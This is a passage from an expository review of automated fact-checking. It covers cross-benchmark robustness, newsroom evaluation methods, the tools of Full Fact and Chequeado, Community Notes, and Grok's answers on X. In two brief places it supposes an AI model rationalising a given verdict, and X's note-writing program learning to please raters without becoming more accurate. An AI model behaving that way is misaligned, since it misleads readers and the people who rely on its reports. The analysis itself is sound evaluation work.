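Hasan and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by prompting the model to point out any conflict between the evidence and the verdict instead of rationalising it. They do not report how often the model did so. They had little reason to find out, since the contest's verdicts all came from professional fact-checkers and an article disputing one would probably match the journalist's article less closely. A direct test would supply deliberately wrong verdicts for some claims and count how often the model points out the conflict, but none of these three teams reports trying it.

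## Testing a system beyond its own benchmark

Fact-checking contests test systems on claims much like those their designers used to tune them, but a newsroom or platform needs to know how a system will perform on unfamiliar material. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, published in August 2026, compares nine models on AVeriTeC and three datasets of scientific claims.

### Three datasets about science

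In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact from citation sentences in biomedical papers. Annotators turned these sentences into short claims without seeing the cited abstracts, and other annotators judged whether the abstracts supported the claims. Since most such claims are true, an expert wrote false versions, avoiding words such as "not", which had revealed many of FEVER's labels. The dataset has 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts. A classifier given only the claim was right 44.5% of the time, compared with about 41% for always answering "supports", so the wording reveals little about the label. Judging a claim often takes outside knowledge. For example, a reader must know that *Drosophila* are fruit flies to see that an abstract reporting longer life in adult *Drosophila* given rapamycin supports the claim that the drug slows ageing in fruit flies.

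*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,535 climate claims from both scientific and sceptical websites. A program trained on FEVER picked five Wikipedia sentences for each claim, and annotators labelled every sentence. A claim counted as disputed if some sentences supported it and others refuted it. Agreement between annotators was only 0.334 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The FEVER-trained model scored 77.7% on FEVER but 38.8% on the undisputed climate claims, where always answering "supports" would have scored 47%.

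ClimateCheck links claims in the style of social media posts to a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. Each label applies to a claim paired with an abstract, so one abstract can support a claim while another doesn't contain enough information to judge it. Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm (2025) report in *The ClimateCheck Dataset* that about two-thirds of the 1,325 claims they collected were originally formal sentences, which a language model rewrote as tweets. A sentence about the declining extent and thickness of Arctic sea ice became "The Arctic sea ice is in trouble!", followed by hashtags. More than half of the claims (741) came from Climate-FEVER, so the two climate datasets are not independent tests.

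### No system leads everywhere

The nine models include classifiers trained on claims alone, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the top two systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, CTU AIC's winning system and the runner-up, SANCTUARY. The most informative macro-F1 scores are:

| | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
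| **Claim only** | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer, a fine-tuned transformer | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| **With retrieved evidence** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| CTU AIC | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

SANCTUARY was by far the best system on SciFact, but on ClimateCheck it did slightly worse than random guessing. The researchers think it suits SciFact because it groups sentences by meaning, and SciFact's annotators marked the sentences that justified each label. Without evidence, Llama 70B scored below random guessing on Climate-FEVER because it labelled over 85% of the claims as refuted, when fewer than 20% were.

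The size of SANCTUARY's drop in performance is uncertain. The study gives its F1 scores for the three ClimateCheck labels as 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37. These average 0.51, not the reported 0.31, so at least one published figure must be wrong. Whichever it is, SANCTUARY did much worse than on SciFact and worse than the classifiers given no evidence.

Which of the two contest systems ranks higher depends on the measure as well as the dataset. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY gave the right verdict for 70.9% of claims and CTU AIC for 60.6%. But on the original AVeriTeC score, which also requires adequate evidence, CTU AIC scored 0.54 and SANCTUARY 0.22. On SciFact, CTU AIC found more of the relevant abstracts, but SANCTUARY's verdicts were 14 points more accurate. On Climate-FEVER, CTU AIC had slightly higher accuracy but lower macro-F1.

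Replacing retrieved text with the annotators' evidence (gold evidence) raised the accuracy of the two Llama models by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. The study concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck, which fits most of its results, though those for ClimateCheck are more complicated.

### Why ignoring the evidence paid off on ClimateCheck

Logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, labelled 60.2% of the ClimateCheck test items correctly using only the claim. Llama 70B, which was also given abstracts retrieved with BM25, got 34.5% right, about the same as random guessing. The study offers two explanations: the retrieved text misled the language models, and the claims' wording contained clues to their labels.

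Retrieval was certainly poor. The top five BM25 results contained only about 6% of the relevant abstracts, partly because informal posts share few words with scientific prose. Without any evidence, Llama 70B scored 53.9%, so the retrieved abstracts appear to have cost it 19 points. The smaller Llama model lost 24. Claude Opus 4.8, the newer model behind the study's FIRE-style agent, also did better with no evidence than with retrieved evidence:

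| Claims judged correctly by Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 51 | 38 |
| Retrieved evidence | 24 | 33 |
| Gold evidence | 55 | 39 |

However, "misled" may be the wrong word for some of these errors. The prompt asked whether the evidence supported the claim, so "not enough information" was the right answer when the retrieved abstract was about something else. The scorer still counted that answer as wrong if the dataset's label was "supports" or "refutes". The researchers report that language models gave this answer too often when the retrieved text was only loosely related to the claim.

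The evidence for give-away wording comes from the trained classifiers. Logistic regression beat random guessing by 27 points of macro-F1 on ClimateCheck, compared with 7 to 15 on the other datasets. The model has no built-in information about the climate, so its score must come from patterns in the training claims. The rewriting may have added some of these patterns. One false claim, that changes in the Earth's orbit are responsible for global warming, begins with "Apparently" and ends with a thinking-face emoji. The study did not test how common such clues are. Llama had no training on ClimateCheck, so its 53.9% needs a different explanation. The score probably reflects information about climate science from its earlier training.

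A third possible cause, which the study does not discuss, is overlap between the training and test data. The study counts 3,199 ClimateCheck claims, but *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports 958 distinct claims, so most of the 3,199 must be claim–abstract pairs. If the researchers divided pairs at random between training and testing, nearly every test claim also appeared in the training data, and a classifier could memorize each claim's usual label.

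The published accuracies suggest that this happened. The scores of both logistic regression classifiers and of both Llama models without evidence correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 605, which is a fifth of the 3,023 pairs in ClimateCheck's training set. The Llama scores with evidence fit a total of 142 but not 605. The Llama scores with and without evidence therefore seem to come from different test items, which makes the losses of 19 and 24 points unreliable.

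Poor retrieval cannot fully explain these results either. Gold evidence added 14 or 15 points on ClimateCheck. The same gain would bring the two Llama models to roughly 42% and 50%, still below their scores without evidence. They seem to judge scientific abstracts poorly. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the annotated abstracts in 2025, it was right only 50% of the time, compared with 61% for Yi-1.5, a model of similar size. The best team in the 2026 ClimateCheck contest used a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, and reached an F1 of 0.74, weighted by label frequency, on the annotated pairs it retrieved. That test differed in several ways, but it suggests that a better model with relevant abstracts can beat a classifier that sees only the claim.

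The study's choice of models and prompts limits its conclusions. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the researchers used one prompt per dataset. SANCTUARY and CTU AIC's system were built to fit the 2025 contest's hardware limits, so stronger systems exist. The labels are also noisy. Two language models reviewed 40 of the errors and classified 38% of them as labelling mistakes or open to debate, though the two models agreed only moderately. The researchers therefore treat differences of less than about five points as noise. A ranking based on a single benchmark is still unreliable, because the changes in rank between datasets are often much larger than five points.

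### Relevant evidence that nobody labelled

Retrieval scores have their own bias because recall counts only the documents that annotators marked as relevant. ClimateCheck's annotators could not read all 394,269 abstracts for every claim, so they mostly judged those that one search pipeline or earlier contestants had found. If they marked four abstracts as relevant to a claim and a system returns five equally good ones that they never saw, the system's recall for that claim is zero.

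The team that came last in retrieval in 2026 may have had a similar problem. It scored 0.105, compared with 0.466 for the leader, but annotators had never judged, on average, four of the five abstracts it returned for each claim. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the unjudged abstracts with a version of Ev2R, which compares evidence fact by fact. The last-placed team came first with 0.67, while the others scored between 0.55 and 0.61. The organisers concluded that the official measures had penalised the team because its evidence was unjudged, rather than because it was poor.

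This is only partly convincing. Their version of Ev2R uses the best unjudged abstract for each claim, so a team with four unjudged abstracts has more chances of a high score than a team with two. The other teams' best abstracts had often been judged already and so were left out of this comparison. The result suggests that some of the last-placed team's evidence was usable, but not that its retrieval was the best. Anyone comparing retrieval systems should read a sample of the unjudged documents before trusting a low recall score.

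### A test procedure

Anyone choosing a system can run similar checks on a few hundred claims. Suppose a newsroom tests one on 200 claims and it gets 164 right, an accuracy of 82%. Always answering "refuted" would score 70%, so the system looks useful. A confusion matrix, which counts the labels the system gave to each kind of claim, gives a less flattering picture. The figures are invented:

| Correct label | Refuted | Supported | Not enough evidence | Conflicting | Total | F1 |
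|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 132 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 140 | 0.89 |
| Supported | 8 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0.77 |
| Not enough evidence | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0.11 |
| Conflicting | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Total given | 155 | 41 | 4 | 0 | 200 | |

The F1 for "refuted", for example, is 2 × 132 / (140 + 155), or 0.89, but the macro-F1 is only 0.44. Of the 20 claims that the evidence does not settle, the system declared 15 refuted and 4 supported. A newsroom that published those verdicts would have made 19 serious mistakes, despite the system's overall accuracy of 82%.

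SANCTUARY's results on AVeriTeC show the same pattern. Its accuracy was 70.9% and its macro-F1 was 0.48. Its F1 was 0.83 for refuted claims and 0.73 for supported ones, but less than 0.20 for each of the other two labels. No model in the study did well on claims with conflicting evidence.

Macro-F1 has its own weakness, because a few claims with rare labels can change it a lot. If the invented system had recognised just one of the four conflicting claims it labelled refuted, its macro-F1 would have risen from 0.44 to 0.52. The newsroom should therefore look at the counts as well as the scores, and collect more claims with the rare labels.

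The next step is to find out how much of the 82% is possible without evidence. A logistic regression classifier trained on the text of other claims shows how often wording alone gives away the verdict, provided that no claim appears in both training and test data. Running the system's own language model without evidence shows how many verdicts it can get right from memory. If either scores 79%, retrieval adds only six correct verdicts in 200, which could be due to chance.

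Running the system with gold evidence, on the same claims and with the same prompt, separates retrieval errors from errors in the verdict step. If accuracy rises from 82% to 92%, better retrieval could add up to about ten points, while the remaining eight points of error come from the verdict step or from wrong labels. Gold evidence can make the verdict step look more accurate than it is, because annotators often choose that evidence after reading the published fact-check.

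The claims should also be newer than the model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 classified 81% of its AVeriTeC sample correctly without evidence, probably because its training data covered many of the claims and perhaps included their fact-checks. If a company does not disclose when the training data ended, the newsroom can use claims made after the model's release.

Even when the test claims are new, the system can still find a fact-check published since. The newsroom should save every page the system retrieves, search those pages for fact-checking sites and articles that quote them, and check publication dates. Instructions to exclude such pages are not enough, as the date error in AVeriTeC's knowledge store showed. Finding an existing fact-check is useful in daily work, but it is claim matching, so the newsroom should separately score the claims for which the system found one.

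Finally, the newsroom should run the system, with its settings unchanged, on a second kind of material. SciFact differs from AVeriTeC in both the style of its claims and the source of its evidence, whereas ClimateCheck shares many claims with Climate-FEVER and so would be a weaker second test. The second dataset should reflect the intended use, since a newsroom that checks only politicians has little reason to reject a system for failing at biomedicine. A poor result may be easy to improve. In Wadden and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on FEVER labelled 67.6% of SciFact examples correctly when given the relevant sentences, and 81.9% after further training on SciFact's 809 training claims.

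More training will not help with every claim. In the 2026 ClimateCheck contest, the two systems that Abu Ahmad and colleagues examined were worst at refuting claims that climate solutions don't work or that climate science is unreliable. Claims about solutions often depend on economics or values, and a scientific abstract is unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts the science. The organisers suggest using other kinds of evidence for such claims, or passing them to a person.

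## What fact-checkers and platforms use

Most benchmarks score a system on its verdicts, but fact-checkers mainly use software for other parts of the job, such as finding claims, transcribing speech and translating. Social media platforms have gone further than newsrooms in automating verdicts. On X, people ask a chatbot whether a post is true and get an answer within seconds.

### What researchers said their systems were for

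Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, examined the introductions of 100 highly cited papers and noted who was supposed to use each system, how and why. The aim in 82 of them was to limit misinformation, but 56 described the use only vaguely. The most common kind of vagueness, in 31 papers, was proposing to identify misinformation without saying what should happen next, such as removal, a warning label or a check by a journalist. The papers that introduced LIAR and FEVER are among the examples given of vague descriptions.

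Of the papers with clearer purposes, 22 aimed to automate fact-checking completely, 18 to assist journalists with it and 8 to help readers directly, though a paper could have several purposes. Only about half of the clear descriptions named the intended users, and only 18% cited research on whether the proposed use would work.

This study is also the source of the 31% figure for evidence retrieval that Warren and colleagues cite. Of the papers that sought to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and 31% included evidence retrieval. Warren and colleagues write that the 81% relied "solely" on classification, which is impossible because the two figures add up to more than 100%. Some papers must have done both. The percentages also describe a small group, probably the 22 or so papers that aimed at full automation. Even so, more than two-thirds of these papers proposed to replace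 fact-checkers without a way to find evidence. The study covers mostly older work, and it may have missed uses that papers described only after their introductions.

### Full Fact's monitoring tools

Full Fact's software collects text from newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media and the official record of Parliament. It splits the text into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), separate models then label the topic, claim type and speaker, and score each claim for check-worthiness. One of these models, a version of BERT, discards predictions and other claims that fact-checkers rarely want. Full Fact says this labelling reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Each morning, staff see the highest-scoring claims under each topic.

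A second tool matches new sentences to claims that Full Fact has recently checked, so that staff can ask a politician or newspaper for a correction. It originally compared sentences by meaning alone and often confused different people or places, so the developers added a component that recognises names. They have since added a generative model, which needs fewer examples to work in a new language.

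Very few sentences match an earlier fact-check. Full Fact's slides *Bad information ruins lives* (2021) put the number at between zero and ten out of 100,000 sentences a day. If the tool wrongly flagged one sentence in a thousand, staff would receive about 100 false alerts a day and at most ten real ones. Claim-matching contests usually test systems on posts that do have a match, so a good score is weak evidence that a system would keep false alerts low.

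People do the rest of the work, from researching the claim to writing and reviewing the article. Full Fact never uses a model to determine whether a claim is true. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use its tools, but its evidence that they save time consists of examples, such as one that found vaccine misinformation in a two-hour podcast.

### Chequeabot in Argentina

Chequeado, a fact-checking organisation in Buenos Aires, built the Spanish-language software Chequeabot. It finds checkable claims in news, speeches, legislative sessions and posts on X, shows whether Chequeado has already checked them, and transcribes live events. In *Chequeabot*, an application for support published by MIT Solve, Chequeado says half the claims it checks come from the software's dashboard. The share was about one in five in 2019, according to Poynter's *Fact-checkers use automation to maximize their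 impact*. Chequeado's journalists still choose among the suggested claims and investigate them.

Sohr and Piccato (2024), two of Chequeado's directors, report that the software cut transcription time by 90% and that one person now does a task that used to take six. The figure is unusually specific, but it covers only transcription, and they do not explain how they measured it. More recently, Chequeado has begun to automate some writing. JournalismAI's *Chequeado* describes an assistant in Google Docs that drafts text and helps to validate sources.

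These two organisations seem fairly typical in how they divide the work. Cuartielles (2026) interviewed representatives of 20 fact-checking organisations in southern Europe in 2024 and found that they used AI mainly for gathering material, monitoring and detection. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) is a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. In 2025, 53.3% had made AI tools part of their workflow, and only 5.1% did not use AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common uses were research or information gathering (77.4%) and translation (55.5%), while 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Most (73%) expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years. Only 5.8% expected it to take the lead, less than half the share who expected this in 2024, even though the models had improved a great deal.

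### ClaimReview and the supply of data

Many fact-checkers add a hidden label called ClaimReview to their articles. It records the claim, who made it and the verdict in a standard form that software can read. For PolitiFact's check of Trump's Macungie speech, the label could hold his sentence about "the typical 401(k)", his name and the rating Mostly False. From 2015, the label let search engines and social media platforms recognise fact-checks, and Google displayed the claim and verdict in its search results.

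The labels also made it much easier to build datasets. AVeriTeC and QuanTemp collected their claims through Google's search service for fact-checks, which uses the labels and saves researchers from writing a separate program to extract claims and verdicts from each fact-checking site. Researchers still have to reconcile the different verdicts that organisations use and find the evidence elsewhere, because ClaimReview records the conclusion but not the reasoning.

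In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview in search results, along with six other kinds of label, because people did not commonly use them. It said the change would not affect page rankings or the use of the labels outside Search. Fact-checkers objected. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) points out that people in the EU had seen labelled fact-checks more than 120 million times in six months of 2024. According to Poynter (2025), a Google spokesperson called the change a "minor cleanup" that had no effect on traffic to the articles. Both claims could be true, since many people may have seen a verdict in the results without clicking through to the article.

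Researchers can still get the data after the change. Google still documents its search service in *Fact Check Tools API*, and Full Fact still labels its articles. But fact-checkers have lost the most visible benefit of adding the labels. If some stop adding them, new datasets will contain fewer claims and overrepresent the organisations that continue. Bill Adair of Duke University, who has long promoted ClaimReview, urges fact-checkers to keep using it so that technology companies are not the only ones with a database of their work.

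There may also be less fact-checking work to label. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026. Ten had opened in 2025, while more than 30 had stopped publishing.

*Google Search is vandalising the internet* reports that, in a small survey by Full Fact, 10% to 15% of searches showed extracts from Full Fact's articles that suggested the opposite of their verdicts. An automated system that reads only these extracts, as some of the agents described earlier do, could easily repeat the mistake.

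### Meta turns to volunteers

For years, Meta paid independent organisations to check posts on its platforms. In January 2025 it decided to end these partnerships in the United States. FactCheck.org, one of the partners, told readers in *Our Partnership with Meta Is Ending* (2025) that it would continue its work. Meta has kept the programme in other countries, and many organisations depend on it. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey covering 2025, the programme supplied an average of 34.3% of respondents' revenue, down from 45.5% the year before. Google's support has shrunk too. Full Fact lost more than £1 million a year in funding from Google, which had helped it build its AI tools (Full Fact, 2025).

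In the United States, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system X developed. Volunteers write short notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In September 2026, Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the company to keep professional fact-checking as well, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

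Meta said that its US programme had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after a year and a half. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor. The number of contributors is therefore a poor guide to how many false posts receive a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, gives a more direct measure, though from a single fact-checking site. Notes covered 3% of the false Instagram posts that the site had debunked.

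### AI-written notes on X

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, but volunteers still decide which ones appear. The largest of these programs is the Community Writer, run by X's own team. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X supplies posts that users have flagged, sometimes by asking its chatbot "@grok is this true?" One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. Versions of Grok, which can search the web and X, then research those posts and draft notes. Other models reject weak drafts, and the program deletes notes that receive poor early ratings.

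In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that volunteers rated helpful enough to display. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, only AI programs had proposed notes, and on 30% only people had. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI notes add to what people write. The growth supports this, but some volunteers may have stopped writing notes they expected a program to write first.

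These figures measure how helpful raters found the notes, and Miller and colleagues did not test whether the notes were accurate. They cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. The Community Writer learns from past ratings, so it could become better at pleasing raters without becoming more accurate.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an independent test. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their program published 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts:

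| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed publicly | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Helpfulness score, counting only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

People on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI notes better ratings on average, yet X displayed a smaller share of them. Timing probably explains much of this difference. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first and then collected more ratings. X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In the last row of the table, where most of this disadvantage is removed, the AI notes come out slightly ahead. Their advantage was largest on subjects such as health, where authoritative sources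 exist, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argues that human writers may still do better on breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how people will interpret them. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and volunteers suggest changes, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

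### "Is this true?"

Many people ask Grok directly instead of using the notes. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10% sample of replies on X that asked Grok whether something was true or correct, or told it to fact-check a post. The sample contained 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, which implies nearly half a million over the two months, counting only requests that used one of a handful of English phrases.

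Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed Community Note, and 84.4% had no note, displayed or not. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. This share depends on Grok being right. A second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with about four in five of Grok's verdicts in a sample, and using Perplexity's verdicts instead gave a similar share (50.2%). Two models can make the same errors, so their agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

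In a study by Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, an earlier version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The fact-checkers' low agreement means that many of these posts had no obvious verdict, so the result does not show how Grok performs on clear-cut claims.

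Benchmarks contain a very different mix of true and false claims from the one people ask about. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles end in a rating of True or Mostly True, according to a count cited by Wack and Warren, and most claims in AVeriTeC are also refuted. GPT-5.4 recognised only 66% of true claims in the test described earlier. If that rate held for the posts people question on X, and half of those posts were true, about one answer in six would call a true post false. Such errors have little effect on overall accuracy when most of a benchmark's claims are false.

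### Should a machine give the verdict?

Full Fact never asks a model whether a claim is true. In February 2025 it wrote that no model could answer reliably, because the answer depends on reasoning and knowledge of the world. Models have improved considerably since then. A better argument for leaving verdicts to people is that they can be held responsible for them. A fact-checker can ask the speaker what a sentence meant, offer a right of reply and publish a correction. Small error rates also become serious at scale. A system that gave verdicts on 20,000 claims a day and was right 95% of the time would publish 1,000 wrong verdicts daily, far more than any newsroom could review.

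The harm also depends on what a platform does with the verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that half of the descriptions of automated content moderation in their sample proposed removing whatever the system classified as false. They doubt that this would work, partly because removed messages may spread more on other platforms. Wrongful removals are also harder for readers to dispute than wrong labels, because readers can't see the removed post.

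Supporters of machine verdicts can reply that without them, most claims would usually not be checked at all. Fact-checkers cannot answer half a million questions in two months, and most of the posts that people asked Grok about had no Community Note. A chatbot can also tell users that a post is true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes saying that questioned posts were accurate, but X's rules do not allow it to display them. Even when machines only assist, a tool that chooses which claims a journalist sees, or which documents come first, can affect the journalist's verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn, for example, that people may trust a claim because a system returns many documents that all derive from one source.

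The case for machine verdicts is strongest when one person asks about one post and can check the answer. Grok's answers are often hard to check, because only 30.4% of those in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. The case for human control is much stronger for labels that everyone sees, and X lets volunteers decide which notes to show. But volunteers have limited time. Of the notes still awaiting a decision in Miller and colleagues' data, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum needed for display. AI programs can write many more notes, but each one needs ratings from the same pool of people.
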